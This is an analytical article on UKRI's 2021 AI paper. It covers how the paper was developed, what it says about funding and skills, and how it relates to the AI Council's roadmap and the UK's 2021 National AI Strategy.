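# UKRI's 2021 paper "Transforming our world with AI"

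## How UKRI came to review its work on AI, 2017 to 2020

In January 2021, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in the United Kingdom, published a 37-page paper on artificial intelligence (AI), *Transforming our world with AI: UKRI's role in embracing the opportunity*. In it, UKRI describes the country's strengths and gaps in AI and sets out what it would seek to support, from basic research and training to what it calls responsible and trustworthy AI. The paper was the public result of the UKRI AI Review, an internal exercise that ran through 2019 and 2020. The AI Council, a committee of independent experts, published its recommendations to government the same month, and the government published its National AI Strategy about eight months later.

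### What UKRI is and why its priorities count

The government created UKRI in April 2018 by joining nine public funding bodies into one. Seven are research councils, each covering a group of disciplines such as medicine, the natural environment or the social sciences. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) covers mathematics and computer science, so it leads on AI. Research England gives English universities block grants for research, and Innovate UK funds innovation in businesses. Innovate UK had made grants for AI-related work since 2005, and in August 2020 the research company Ipsos MORI took on a review of what some of that money had achieved.

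A research council awards much of its money by competition. It publishes a call that sets the subject, the sum and the deadline. Universities submit proposals, expert panels rank them, and the council funds as many of the best as its budget allows. In autumn 2019, for instance, EPSRC offered up to £11.7 million for a single hub to coordinate research on trustworthy autonomous systems for up to four years, according to an EPSRC update attached to the *Minutes of the 52nd meeting of the UK Computing Research Executive Committee* (2019) of UKCRC, a body of senior computing researchers. Doctoral training can receive far more. An earlier EPSRC briefing, in UKCRC's *Minutes of the 50th meeting of the UK Computing Research Executive Committee* (2019), put UKRI's investment in 16 AI Centres for Doctoral Training at £101 million. These university centres train PhD students in cohorts on one theme,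 and EPSRC expected them to support about 985 students.

Whoever writes the calls therefore has a large say in what the country's researchers work on and whom its universities train. Chi Onwurah, chairing the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's session with UKRI's outgoing chief executive (*Oral evidence*, 2025), said UKRI accounts for almost half of the UK's public science and innovation funding. A university department or company can use a statement of UKRI's priorities to guess which calls are coming and plan its hiring and partnerships.

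UKRI's paper is not law, and ministers did not issue it as government policy. On 22 February 2021, a few weeks after the paper came out, ministers replied to a House of Lords report on AI. Their reply, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), refers several times to the AI Council's recommendations but does not mention UKRI's paper. A funder can bind researchers only through the conditions it attaches to grants, and UKRI had such conditions in mind. In a letter to the Lords, the science minister Amanda Solloway described a plan for UKRI to set principles and expectations for everyone doing AI research with its money (Solloway, 2020).

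### The Hall-Pesenti review and the AI Sector Deal

The government began developing AI policy before UKRI existed. In October 2017 it published an independent review, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, by the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) contains 18 proposals on data, skills, research and the uptake of AI. Several were for bodies that would soon be part of UKRI or depend on its money. Hall and Pesenti wanted at least 200 more PhD places in AI, with the number growing every year, and an international fellowship scheme to bring researchers to the UK. They wanted EPSRC and the Science and Technology Facilities Council, another research council, to help coordinate demand for computing capacity. They also wanted the Alan Turing Institute, then limited to five universities,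 to become the national institute for AI and data science. EPSRC had been paying about £5 million a year towards the institute's running costs since 2015.

In 2018 the UK government agreed the AI Sector Deal with industry and universities. The deal was worth close to £1 billion, and the government presented it as a response to Hall and Pesenti. UKRI handled much of the research side, including the 16 doctoral centres and the later rounds of the Turing AI Fellowships. The government had set aside £50 million for the fellowships as a whole. Other public bodies handled other parts of the deal, such as the Office for Students, which ran the competition for 2,500 places on AI and data science conversion courses for graduates of other subjects.

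The deal set up two new bodies. The Office for AI was a unit of civil servants, shared by the business and digital departments, whose job was to coordinate AI policy across government. The AI Council, which Hall and Pesenti had proposed, was a non-statutory committee of experts from business, universities and the public sector. It advised ministers and encouraged the use of AI, with the Office for AI as its secretariat. Members sat as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page. The entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub chaired the council, and Hall joined as "Skills Champion", according to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On*. The council first met formally on 9 September 2019. It then set up working groups on data, on skills and diversity, and on public narratives about AI, and about 500 people and organisations responded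 to an invitation to take part.

ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* lists Sir Mark Walport, then UKRI's chief executive, and Adrian Smith, the director of the Alan Turing Institute, among the council's first members. Some of the people who advised the government on AI therefore also funded AI research, which matters when reading the documents of January 2021.

### How UKRI ran the review

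The review was under way by the spring of 2019. On 17 April UKRI announced four regional workshops for researchers, companies and policymakers. Research Professional News reported that they would be held in Edinburgh, Bristol, Birmingham and London between 15 and 31 May. The workshops were meant to map the current state of AI research and innovation, find areas of opportunity, and identify barriers and ways to overcome them. Edge Hill University's *UKRI artificial intelligence regional workshops* (2019), a notice to its researchers, adds that the review was expected to lead to a UKRI strategy for supporting AI.

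EPSRC did much of the daily work. Earlier in 2019 it had formed an AI and Robotics team under Anna Angus-Smyth because both fields were gaining prominence. According to the EPSRC update that UKCRC circulated in October, the team had spent much of the year on the review with colleagues across UKRI. At the time, EPSRC expected to publish the outcomes in early 2020 and use them to set the direction of UKRI's support for AI.

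The review involved three groups: a Steering Group, a Project Group and an External Advisory Group. The paper's first annex lists their members, under a title that separates UKRI's groups from external advisers. The Steering Group and the Project Group were therefore probably internal, and outside experts probably had only an advisory role. The second annex is a four-page alphabetical list of the stakeholders UKRI engaged. Its length suggests a broad consultation, but the list does not show whose advice changed the text.

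On 9 March 2020 UKRI took the review to the AI Council. The minutes (AI Council, 2020) list 15 members and two ministers, Solloway and the digital minister Caroline Dinenage. Walport sent his apologies. Kathryn Magnay was the only UKRI official present, so she probably introduced the review and its vision and explained how the Council could help connect it to the rest of the UK's work on AI. Members compared the review with their own working groups' work and discussed how the two bodies could build a "structural connection" between the review's ambition and the direction of wider AI policy.

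The minutes record no decision on what that connection would be, but one was needed because a plan from either UKRI or the AI Council would leave large gaps unless the other body took it up. UKRI could fund doctoral centres and research programmes, but it had no control over visas, school teaching, the release of public data or how the National Health Service buys software, all of which affect whether AI research produces useful results. The AI Council could raise all of these with ministers but had no research budget.

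Shortly after the March meeting, the Council turned to helping the government with COVID-19 and paused its working groups, as Solloway told the Lords in August. The promised publication did not appear in early 2020, but the minister could already draw on the review's findings. In her letter, she described the need for more work on trustworthy AI as a consistent message throughout the review and linked it to the planned principles for researchers. Under those principles, researchers would be asked to anticipate unintended uses and consequences of their work, reflect on them and act on them.

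On 17 September 2020 an EPSRC representative, most likely its executive chair Dame Lynn Gladden, who attended as an observer, told the AI Council how UKRI was preparing its bid for money in the government's Comprehensive Spending Review. The preparations covered the AI review, which was still in progress, and the growth of the Alan Turing Institute. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2020), the representative thought that UKRI's vision fitted well with the Council's forthcoming roadmap and welcomed the work to align the two groups' messages. Council members broadly agreed that the Turing should grow into a nationwide brand supporting regional networks.

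This is the closest thing on record to the "structural connection" of March. UKRI and the AI Council had talked to each other before making the recommendations that their two documents share, so their agreement is much stronger evidence of a coordinated case to the Treasury than of two separate inquiries reaching the same conclusion.

### A strategy or a statement

Ministers expected something grander than the paper UKRI published. On 14 October 2020 Solloway gave evidence to a Lords committee that was following up an earlier inquiry into AI. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired that inquiry, asked whether the government was where it wanted to be on its AI strategy. Solloway replied that future plans would come through a review of foreign and defence policy, a digital strategy and "the upcoming UKRI AI strategy" (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020).

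The word "strategy" had been in use since the 2019 workshops, but it is not in the title of the paper UKRI published. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* calls the paper a "statement" that followed an "extensive review exercise", and UKRI's *Moving forward* describes its contents as "aspirations". In February 2026 UKRI published a document that the announcement on WiredGov called its "first-ever AI Strategy", so by then UKRI did not count the 2021 paper as one.

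UKRI has not explained the change of label. One plausible reason is the spending review. A strategy normally commits an organisation to spending certain sums on certain things, and in autumn 2020 UKRI was still making its case for funding. UKRI could publish a statement of aspirations before its funding was decided.

### When the paper came out

The PDF of the paper on UKRI's website has 120221 in its file name, which suggests that it was published on 12 February 2021, but other evidence points to January.

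UKRI released the paper in January 2021, almost certainly between the 6th and the 27th. In the first recommendation of its *AI Roadmap*, published on 6 January, the AI Council urged the government to build on the "soon to be published UKRI AI review", and a footnote gave the expected publication date as early 2021. The Council may have finished its text days or weeks before releasing it, so the earlier date is less certain than the later one. On 27 January the technology trade association techUK posted a notice, *UKRI publish new report 'Transforming our world with AI'* (2021), which described the report as recently published and linked to the full text.

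The digits in the file name most likely record the day someone uploaded the file. Other documents on the same site follow this pattern. EPSRC (2022) posted the minutes of a December 2019 council meeting under the digits 130522, which can only mean 13 May 2022, more than two years after the meeting. *Minutes of the UKRI Board Meeting* (Marchment, 2025) records a meeting of 14 May 2025. The board approved those minutes on 16 July, and the file name contains the digits 020925, or 2 September.

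The February file is probably a fresh upload of the January paper, not a revision. The aims that techUK listed in January, three for research and seven for the conditions that research needs, match the February file's executive summary almost word for word and in the same order. UKRI could have made a small correction elsewhere in the text, but no source mentions a second edition.

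## What the 2021 paper says

In the paper, UKRI argues that AI will change most of the economy and that the UK needs better AI technology to benefit fully. In the executive summary, it calls for a next generation of AI that people can trust and that has a real effect on social, economic and environmental problems. UKRI lists eleven areas it would support to achieve this.

### A technology for every industry

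UKRI describes AI as a "General Purpose Technology", a term economists use for inventions such as the steam engine and electric power, which spread to many industries and changed how each of them worked. UKRI expects AI to fulfil this potential by about 2041 and to affect business, society, the environment and daily life. In 2021 it thought AI still had a long way to go, and that the UK needed more research and innovation to develop technology with the new capabilities required for real-world use.

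The economic forecast supports funding research because the predicted gains require new AI capabilities. If the AI of 2021 had been good enough, the UK could have gained a great deal just by persuading more organisations to use it, and public money might have been better spent on advice and training for businesses than on new research. UKRI wanted both new research and wider use of AI. According to techUK's summary of the paper, the economic benefits would depend on commercialisation as well as on research and development.

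### The estimate of a 20 to 25% gain

On *AI review*, the web page that introduces the paper, UKRI cites an estimate that leading countries could gain "an extra 20-25% of economic growth and productivity" from AI over the next decade. UKRI's list of references includes the source of the estimate, *Notes from the AI frontier*, a discussion paper by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey.

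The McKinsey Global Institute simulated how companies might adopt five kinds of AI: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, the automation of routine office processes, and advanced machine learning. In the average simulation, about 70% of companies adopt at least one kind by 2030, but fewer than half absorb all five. The model counts gains to companies, wider effects on the economy and the costs of the transition. McKinsey estimated that AI could add $13 trillion to global economic activity by 2030, which is about 16% more GDP than at the time of the study, or 1.2% of additional growth a year. Leading countries could gain 20 to 25%, and developing countries only about 5 to 15%.

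UKRI's wording is unclear about what these percentages measure. McKinsey's researchers wrote of "net economic benefits, compared with today", which suggests an economy a fifth to a quarter larger by 2030. To reach that size over the roughly 12 years that the global figures imply, an economy would need between 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points of extra growth every year. A reader of UKRI's version could instead think that growth would be a fifth to a quarter faster. An economy growing at 2% a year would then grow at 2.5% at most, and after 12 years it would be only about 6% larger than without AI.

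The estimate was also for "leading countries" rather than the UK specifically. McKinsey uses the term for countries that lead in adopting AI, so the UK would have to become one of them to gain so much. The AI Council (2021), writing in the same month as UKRI, cited estimates of a 10% increase in UK GDP in 2030, about half as much. The two figures need not conflict, since they may rest on different models and measure different things.

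In McKinsey's simulation, the gains depend heavily on how quickly companies adopt AI and how far they build it into their work. McKinsey also expected the benefits to build slowly and then accelerate, with a contribution to growth at least three times larger by 2030 than over the first five years. The study therefore gives stronger support to UKRI's aim of helping businesses use AI than to the claim that the UK needs a new generation of the technology. McKinsey presented the simulation only as a guide to what could happen, based on the best knowledge available.

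### Third for research, eleventh for impact

UKRI says that the UK ranks third in the world for research and innovation in AI but only eleventh for its ability to "realise innovation and impact from it". techUK called this difference "a real gap and opportunity".

The source is probably the Global AI Index, which the news company Tortoise Media released in December 2019. UKRI also lists the index among its references. Its creator, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, explained the method in an interview with Zicari (2020), *On The Global AI Index. Interview with Alexandra Mousavizadeh*. Tortoise compared 54 countries on about 150 indicators, such as the number of data scientists, publications in leading journals and investment in AI companies, then weighted and combined them into one score for each country's "capacity" in AI.

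The UK came third in the overall ranking, behind the United States and China. The ranking covered talent and private investment as well as research. The United States scored almost twice as highly as China, so the UK's score was at most a little more than half the American one. Mousavizadeh credited the UK's place to its talent pool and academic reputation, and said that slow patent applications had held the country back.

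UKRI's web page does not explain what the eleventh place measures. It was most likely one of the index's narrower rankings. Tortoise scored research and development separately in a later edition, described in Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy*, and "development" is the closest match to UKRI's wording. If UKRI did use that category, the third place may also have been for research alone. The eleventh place might then reflect things like patents and contributions to software code, which would be weak evidence of whether British hospitals or factories were benefiting from AI.

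Mousavizadeh acknowledged the method's limits. The weights were subjective, even though experts had agreed on them, but Tortoise's tests suggested that changing them made little difference. Tortoise had to fill in the roughly 4.5% of data that was missing. She told Zicari that adjusting for a country's size produced very different rankings.

Other rankings may not provide much independent confirmation either. The journal article *Global indicators and AI policy* finds that such indices use overlapping concepts and share data. It also warns that their emphasis on competition for talent can draw attention away from other policy options, such as laws and institutions to deal with the ethics of AI. Tortoise had left ethics out of its index, partly because experts did not agree on what good practice was.

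The rankings are reasonable evidence that the UK was strong in AI. They are weaker evidence of a gap between research and impact, and they do not show its cause. Such a gap might come from too little investment, slow patenting or managers who did not know what AI could do, and more research would not directly fix any of these. UKRI's list of areas to support is broad enough to cover several possible causes.

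### The eleven areas

A diagram in the paper divides the areas into four kinds of research and innovation and seven conditions that researchers and businesses need. The executive summary has ten aims rather than eleven because it includes real-world use in the aim on responsible AI.

The four kinds of research and innovation are:

- "creative" next-generation technology, which would come from discovery-led research, where curiosity about a scientific question matters more than an immediate use;
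- new capabilities for responsible AI;
- AI that works in the real world;
- application-driven research, which starts from a practical problem.

UKRI wanted to bring researchers and innovators together with "problem owners", meaning organisations with a problem to solve. A hospital that needs to read scans faster would be one. The paper has headings for eight fields of application: business, science, health, environment and energy, farming and food, defence and security, the creative industries, and government.

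Short case studies show the range of work that public money could support. One is about using AI to understand COVID-19, and another is about LabGenius, a company that uses AI to discover protein-based medicines. In a third, a small grant for a feasibility study helped launch a technology business worth millions of pounds. A fourth is about a British band that used AI developed in the UK to rework a chart-topping album. A funder naturally picks its successes for a paper like this, so the cases don't show what a typical grant achieves.

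Of the seven conditions, two are about people and about how the research community organises itself, and both have their own sections below. The others are:

**Business.** UKRI wanted to help companies develop and use AI to become more productive, resilient and competitive. The UK government was already funding this kind of work. Its *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021), which lists what the 2018 deal had paid for, includes £13 million for 40 projects in AI and data analytics.

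**Data and compute.** UKRI wanted neither data nor compute (the computing power needed to develop and run AI systems) to be "a barrier to research and innovation". UKRI does not define this aim in the summary, for example by saying how much computing power would be enough. The paper's references suggest what UKRI could build on, including Health Data Research UK and Administrative Data Research UK, which help researchers to use health records and government data, and the Hartree Centre, which gives companies access to supercomputers. The references also include a report on data trusts, in which an independent steward decides who may use a set of data and for what. The UK government had already run three data trust pilots with Innovate UK and the Open Data Institute, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich.

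UKRI regarded work across disciplines and sectors as necessary for advances in AI. Building a system that predicts floods, for instance, takes people who understand rivers as well as people who understand machine learning.

UKRI wanted to collaborate internationally on excellent research and shared opportunities. EPSRC alone was funding more than 100 AI collaborations between the UK and the United States, according to the UK government.

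UKRI wanted to make public engagement part of research and innovation, so that researchers would hear the public's views while they could still change what they were building.

### Skills: what UKRI wanted and what was already running

UKRI aimed to recruit, develop and retain "the best people with the broadest skills", including both those who would use AI and those who would create it. The paper has a heading on developing diverse talent across the UK, and it cites a LinkedIn report on the UK's fastest-growing jobs.

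The government and UKRI were already paying for much of this when the paper came out. The largest part was the 16 Centres for Doctoral Training. The UK government put their funding at up to £100 million and expected 1,000 new PhDs over five years, close to EPSRC's earlier figures. That comes to about £100,000 of public money per student and about 200 students a year. The yearly number matches Hall and Pesenti's minimum, but the scheme as announced does not show the yearly growth they wanted.

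The Turing AI Fellowships were for established and promising researchers whom universities might otherwise lose to technology companies or other countries. By May 2021 the UK government had announced £46 million for the fellowships, less than the £50 million originally set aside.

Two schemes were for master's students. In one, companies paid for places on AI courses, for work placements, or for both. The government named 18 companies that had taken part since April 2019, including DeepMind, BAE Systems and Welsh Water. The other scheme, the Sector Deal's conversion courses, offered government-funded scholarships to up to 1,000 students. In an April 2024 letter to a House of Lords committee, Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, said these scholarships were for students from groups underrepresented in the technology industry.

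These schemes already covered recruiting, training and retaining specialists, so UKRI's aim for specialist skills mostly amounted to continuing them. They offered less to people who would use AI without becoming specialists, such as nurses, civil servants or managers of small firms. Even the conversion courses were for graduates ready to take a master's degree. If the UK's weakness was in putting AI to use, training for non-specialists was probably the larger gap.

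### Responsible and trustworthy AI

UKRI calls AI "responsible and trustworthy" if its designers understand the real-world setting in which people will use it and draw on what the public thinks. UKRI presents this mainly as a research problem, which calls for "new capabilities and understanding". One of the case studies, for example, is about making algorithmic decisions fairer.

The setting matters because a system can perform well in the laboratory and fail in use. A diagnostic tool trained on scans from one hospital may make more mistakes at another with different machines and patients. Public opinion is a less reliable guide because people can trust a system that makes serious errors or distrust one that works well. Researchers would still need to test whether a system deserved trust, and the executive summary does not give a test for that. The principles for researchers that Solloway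 described in 2020 would have helped to fill this gap.

None of the paper's headings or eleven areas is about regulating AI. The heading on government policy covers using AI to make policy and run public services. No heading or area is about risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems or using them to build weapons. UKRI probably left out regulation because it is a funder and has no power to regulate. That does not explain as well why it left out the risks from advanced AI, since a funder can pay for research on making advanced systems safe. Some research on trustworthy AI would be relevant to those risks, but UKRI did not make them a separate priority.

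### A central organisation for AI research

UKRI also proposed a central organisation, "building on the successes of The Alan Turing Institute", to connect the research community more closely. AI researchers in the UK work in many universities, companies and public bodies, and often in different disciplines. The organisation could introduce groups that work on the same problem, help businesses find the right experts, and represent the field abroad.

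The wording does not make clear whether this organisation would be an expanded Turing or a new body modelled on it. An expanded Turing seems more likely, because in September 2020 UKRI and the AI Council had discussed plans for the institute to grow.

Either option carried a risk, because a single organisation can coordinate research only if universities outside it trust it to treat them fairly. The Turing had begun with just five universities. The executive summary does not cover how UKRI would choose the organisation's leaders, what it would cost or whether it would award grants. Years later, an independent review commissioned by UKRI found scientific excellence at the Turing but also a need for clearer focus, stronger governance and better value for money, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*.

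### Existing money and new commitments

The largest sum in the paper is for work UKRI was already funding, its "current investment portfolio", which it puts at more than £1 billion. UKRI divides the portfolio into research and innovation, people and skills, and key strategic investments. From largest to smallest, the three amounts are £530 million, £410 million and £135 million, which total £1,075 million. The doctoral centres, at about £100 million, would account for just under a tenth of that.

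The total is the combined value of investments, many of which run for several years, so UKRI spent much less than £1 billion on AI in any one year. The strategic investments also include projects "using or supporting" the development of AI, so some of the money may have gone to work in which AI was only a tool. Because old grants end as new ones begin, the total can stay much the same while the projects change. In 2024 Donelan still described the portfolio as more than £1 billion, even though it by then included new research hubs.

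UKRI attached no new money, numerical targets or deadlines to its vision, its eleven areas or the aims in the paper's summary. The 20-year outlook is a forecast about AI and sets UKRI no deadline. UKRI also used cautious wording, saying that it "will aim to support" research and "will seek to ensure" good conditions for it. When UKRI announced its strategy in 2026, however, it gave sums for particular projects, such as up to £250 million for cloud computing.

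Without such figures, universities and companies could tell from the paper which subjects UKRI favoured but not how much it would spend on them or when. They would also find it hard to show later that UKRI had fallen short, because an aim such as retaining the best people has no clear point of failure, unlike a promise of 200 new doctoral students a year.

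## The AI Council's roadmap and the National AI Strategy, January to September 2021

The AI Council backed UKRI's aims before UKRI released its paper. In the first of the 16 recommendations in its *AI Roadmap*, the Council asked the government to invest more in AI over the long term, attract talented people from abroad, and find new ways to bring researchers, disciplines and industries together. It told ministers to build on the government's R&D Roadmap of July 2020 and on the suggestions in UKRI's review, but did not single out any of UKRI's suggestions.

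### What the Council asked for

The Council grouped its recommendations under four themes:

- three on research: more public money, a nationwide role for the Alan Turing Institute, and "moonshots", which are risky programmes built around one ambitious goal;
- three on skills: a ten-year programme of advanced training, measures to widen diversity, and a basic understanding of AI and data for everyone;
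- four on data, infrastructure and trust: better access to data, standards for governing its use, public scrutiny of automated decisions, and the UK's position among the other leading AI countries;
- six on adoption: AI in business, support for start-ups, AI in the public sector, and its use for climate change, defence and health.

The Council wanted the government to "double down" on what it had already funded. It drew on the views of more than 100 experts besides its own members, and many of those involved had ties to UKRI. Walport sat on the Council. In its acknowledgements, the Council thanked Gladden of EPSRC and Dame Ottoline Leyser, who had succeeded Walport as UKRI's chief executive. It also thanked Mousavizadeh, whose index was probably UKRI's source for the UK's ranking.

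A footnote suggests that the drafters also shared material. The Council cites McKinsey's estimate for leading countries there and, like UKRI, describes the gain as 20 to 25% in "economic growth and productivity", whereas McKinsey had written of net economic benefits. The two sets of drafters are unlikely to have made the same change independently, so one probably borrowed from the other or both used the same briefing.

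### Where the roadmap and UKRI's paper differ

The two bodies agreed most closely on the Alan Turing Institute. UKRI had left it unclear whether its proposed central organisation would be the Turing itself, but the Council said explicitly that it should be. It suggested that the Turing act as the headquarters of a national network of physical or virtual research centres, and it asked for assured long-term public funding. It also criticised the institute's original membership model, which it thought had unintentionally excluded excellent research teams. The Turing's director, Adrian Smith, sat on the Council, so those supporting the funding request included the head of the institute that would receive the money.

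The Council went much further on skills than UKRI, which had given no numbers. It thought unmet demand could justify five to ten times as many training places as the Hall-Pesenti review had proposed, and wanted the government to sustain the expansion for at least a decade. It gave a single range for apprenticeships, master's courses and PhDs. Hall and Pesenti had wanted 200 extra PhD places a year, so the same increase for PhDs alone would mean 1,000 to 2,000. At the existing doctoral centres' cost per student, each year's intake would cost £100 million to £200 million, or one to two times what those centres had received for five years of intakes.

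The Council also looked beyond specialists and wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works, and every teacher to be trained in the subject. For adults, it proposed an online academy and tax relief for companies that retrained their staff. UKRI had no control over schools or taxes, which may explain why its own aims for skills were narrower.

UKRI wanted to prevent poor access to data from holding research back, and the Council's roadmap proposed steps towards this. The government would announce which public data it planned to release, when, and on what conditions. Lawyers and other experts would write standard agreements for companies to use when sharing data with each other. Both documents refer to the FAIR principles, a widely used standard under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

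UKRI and the Council differed most over public trust. UKRI treated it mainly as a research problem, while the Council thought the public also needed legal powers over systems already in use. The Council suggested a Public Interest Data Bill that would provide transparency about automated decisions, a right for the public to give meaningful input, and enforceable sanctions. At least in the short term, such a law would help a person refused a benefit by an algorithm more than a better research programme would.

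The Council's main request was for a national AI strategy, which UKRI did not ask for in its summary or its eleven areas. The Council said its roadmap was not a draft of that strategy. Because the government could not do everything at once, the Council wanted a strategy to set priorities and a timetable. It also pointed to foreign competition, noting that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to its national strategy up to 2025 and France €1.5 billion up to 2022.

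### From a recommendation to a strategy

In late 2020, the House of Lords Liaison Committee had also called for an AI strategy, with a five-year term and a Cabinet committee to oversee it. The law firm briefing *National AI Strategy step change for the AI economy in the UK* (CMS Law-Now, 2021) treats the Lords' report as one of the first important publications to foreshadow the national strategy.

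In its reply to the Lords on 22 February 2021, the UK government said only that it was considering the Council's recommendation of a written strategy. On 11 March, the Secretary of State told the Council that the government had that day committed to publishing a National AI Strategy in 2021, according to the UK AI Council's *AI Council Meeting Minutes 11 March 2021* (2021). The Council was to play a leading part in informing the strategy. It was separate from the forthcoming UKRI strategy that Solloway had mentioned to the Lords in October 2020.

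On 18 May the Office for AI presented the strategy's emerging themes to the Council. Members had already held round-table discussions to advise officials, and further events with business groups were planned, according to the UK AI Council's *Minutes* (2021). Leyser, UKRI's chief executive, attended as an observer and so heard the themes four months before the strategy was published. The minutes record no comment from her.

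A parliamentary group on AI held three meetings between June and September on what the National AI Strategy should look like (APPG AI, *Artificial Intelligence Policy Regulation*, 2023). The Council's roadmap and UKRI's review were listed together as background for a policy conference timed to feed into the strategy (Westminster Forum Projects, *Future for AI*, 2021). People interested in AI policy therefore knew of UKRI's paper while officials were writing the strategy.

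The Council and the Turing also ran an online survey of people working in and around AI. The government later quoted three of the results:

- 81% agreed that there were significant barriers to recruiting and retaining top AI talent in their field in the UK;
- 18% agreed that the current workforce had enough training in AI skills available to it;
- 72% agreed that the government should take steps to increase buyers' confidence and AI capability.

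These figures show strong support among people who knew the field, but many respondents probably stood to benefit from more spending on it. The question about buyers also closely follows the wording of the Council's eleventh recommendation. The survey therefore partly tested whether the Council's own community agreed with the Council, and is weaker independent evidence of what the UK needed.

### The three pillars

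The government published its ten-year strategy on 22 September 2021. Ministers presented it to Parliament as a "step change" in the government's approach (UK Parliament, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2021).

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) has three pillars. The first is investing in the people, data, compute and finance that AI development needs over the long term. The second is spreading the use of AI to every region and industry. The third is governing AI in a way that protects the public and encourages innovation.

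Ministers agreed with the Council that the gap between the supply of AI skills and the demand for them was large and growing. But they mostly promised to continue the existing fellowships, doctoral centres and master's courses, and did not commit to the fivefold or tenfold expansion the Council had proposed. New visa routes, short courses for adults and work on AI in schools would help, but none was the ten-year programme of advanced training that the Council had wanted.

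### The National AI Research and Innovation Programme

UKRI's main task under the strategy was to launch a National AI Research and Innovation (R&I) Programme. The government thought British AI research was rich but "siloed", with researchers in different disciplines working too separately. The programme would align UKRI's funding schemes across all the research councils and Innovate UK, work with businesses and government departments, and help turn basic discoveries into usable systems.

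The programme had five aims. Each has at least a partial counterpart in the summary of UKRI's paper.

| Aim of the programme | What it would support | Closest passage in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Discover and develop transformative new AI technologies | Basic research on low-power AI, difficult and varied data, reasoning, the mathematics of AI, and how people and AI interact; technical and social research on making AI responsible and trustworthy | Discovery-led research to produce the "next generation of transformative AI technologies"; ways to make AI "responsible and trustworthy" |
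| Make the most of researchers' creativity and adventure | Ways to explore high-risk ideas; further funding for the most promising | "creative discovery-led research", with no separate aim for high-risk ideas or follow-on funding |
| Build new research and innovation capacity | Fellowships and training for current and future leaders; easier movement between universities and other employers; more data scientists and software engineers | "recruiting, developing, and retaining the best people with the broadest skills" |
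| Connect AI research and innovation across the UK | Regional groupings of researchers and innovators, joined in a national network with the Turing as its hub | A "networked and interconnected" community, convened by a central organisation that builds on the Turing |
| Support the AI sector and the adoption of AI | Research on national priorities such as health and net zero; work with public bodies; innovation in companies | Application-driven research with "problem owners"; help for businesses to develop and deploy AI |

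The match is closest for new technologies, skills and networks, and loosest for creativity and adventure. UKRI had wanted creative research, but the idea of funding high-risk work is closer to the Council's moonshots. The moonshots are not an exact match either, because a moonshot starts from a chosen goal, while this part of the programme would let researchers explore their own ideas.

The strategy also covers several of UKRI's other areas. The Office for AI and UKRI would together study how much compute the country needed and launch a scheme for industries that had much to gain from AI but had so far made little use of it. The programme's leaders would help to engage the public. For international work, ministers looked to the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme and an existing declaration with the United States on AI research.

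### How far UKRI's paper shaped the strategy

UKRI's work very probably influenced the research programme. There is much less reason to think that it influenced the rest of the strategy.

The strongest reason is that UKRI was going to run the programme, and officials are unlikely to have set out five aims for it without UKRI's help. UKRI's staff had just spent two years deciding what they wanted to support, so they would naturally have offered the same ideas. The ideas could have reached the strategy this way even if nobody in the Office for AI had read the paper.

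Some of the wording supports this. UKRI had wanted to ensure that access to data and compute was "not a barrier to research and innovation". In the strategy, the government wanted to ensure that access to computing power was "not a barrier to future AI research and innovation". The Council had also asked for large-scale computing, but in different words.

Other similarities are weaker evidence because the Council used similar language. Ministers wanted to build on "the success of The Alan Turing Institute" and UKRI wanted to build on its "successes", but the Council had also written of building on the institute's "existing success". The plan for regional groupings with the Turing at the centre is closer to the Council's proposal than to UKRI's. The Council had also used the phrase "responsible and trustworthy AI".

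UKRI presented the programme as a continuation of its own work. On the day of publication, Gladden said that UKRI "fully embraces the opportunity of AI", which echoes the paper's subtitle. She added that UKRI was working with its partners to establish a national programme in which "world-leading researchers and innovators will thrive", according to KeyFacts Energy's *UKRI welcomes government's national AI strategy* (2021). The paper uses almost the same phrase. Her statement is good evidence of how UKRI saw the programme, but it does not show what the government's drafters had read, because she was speaking after the strategy was written and for the body that would run the programme.

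The main evidence against UKRI's 2021 paper having had a large influence on the National AI Strategy is that the government credited the AI Council instead. It wrote that the Council had played "a central role" in gathering evidence for the strategy, and described the Council's roadmap as a valuable set of recommendations. The strategy neither named UKRI's 2021 paper nor linked to it, although it did link to an August 2021 report by UKRI on the impact of UKRI's AI funding. In February 2026, by contrast, the government stated in the notes to its *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* that UKRI's new strategy built on the 2021 paper.

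Common sources could also explain some of the overlap. UKRI and the government both drew on the AI Sector Deal and the 2020 National Data Strategy, and almost any plan for British AI research in 2021 would have included doctoral training, fellowships and the Alan Turing Institute. Agreement on these subjects is therefore weak evidence that either influenced the other.

On one of its web pages, UKRI bases its vision for AI on five foundations: new capability, greater capacity, wider benefits through growth and adoption, "adventure and creativity", and stronger connections. These match the programme's five aims almost one for one, including the unusual pairing of creativity with adventure. If UKRI wrote the list before September 2021, the government probably took the programme's aims from UKRI. But UKRI last updated the page on 18 March 2024, and may have adapted the list from the strategy.

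The Council and the Lords, which had both publicly called for a national strategy, did more than UKRI to bring one about. UKRI's most likely contribution was to the content of the programme it would run.

### Regulation and the risks of advanced AI

The government also took on two subjects missing from UKRI's eleven areas, one of which was regulation. Since 2018 it had held that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, should deal with AI in their own fields. It now acknowledged that under this approach regulators might contradict each other and leave some problems uncovered. It promised a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, in early 2022. The options were to remove some existing rules, keep the current approach, or add principles for AI that would apply in every industry.

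The other subject was the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. The government wrote that it took seriously the risk of "non-aligned" AGI, which would pursue goals that conflicted with what people wanted. The Council's 16 recommendations do not mention this risk either, although the Council had urged the government to plan for the next 10 to 50 years.

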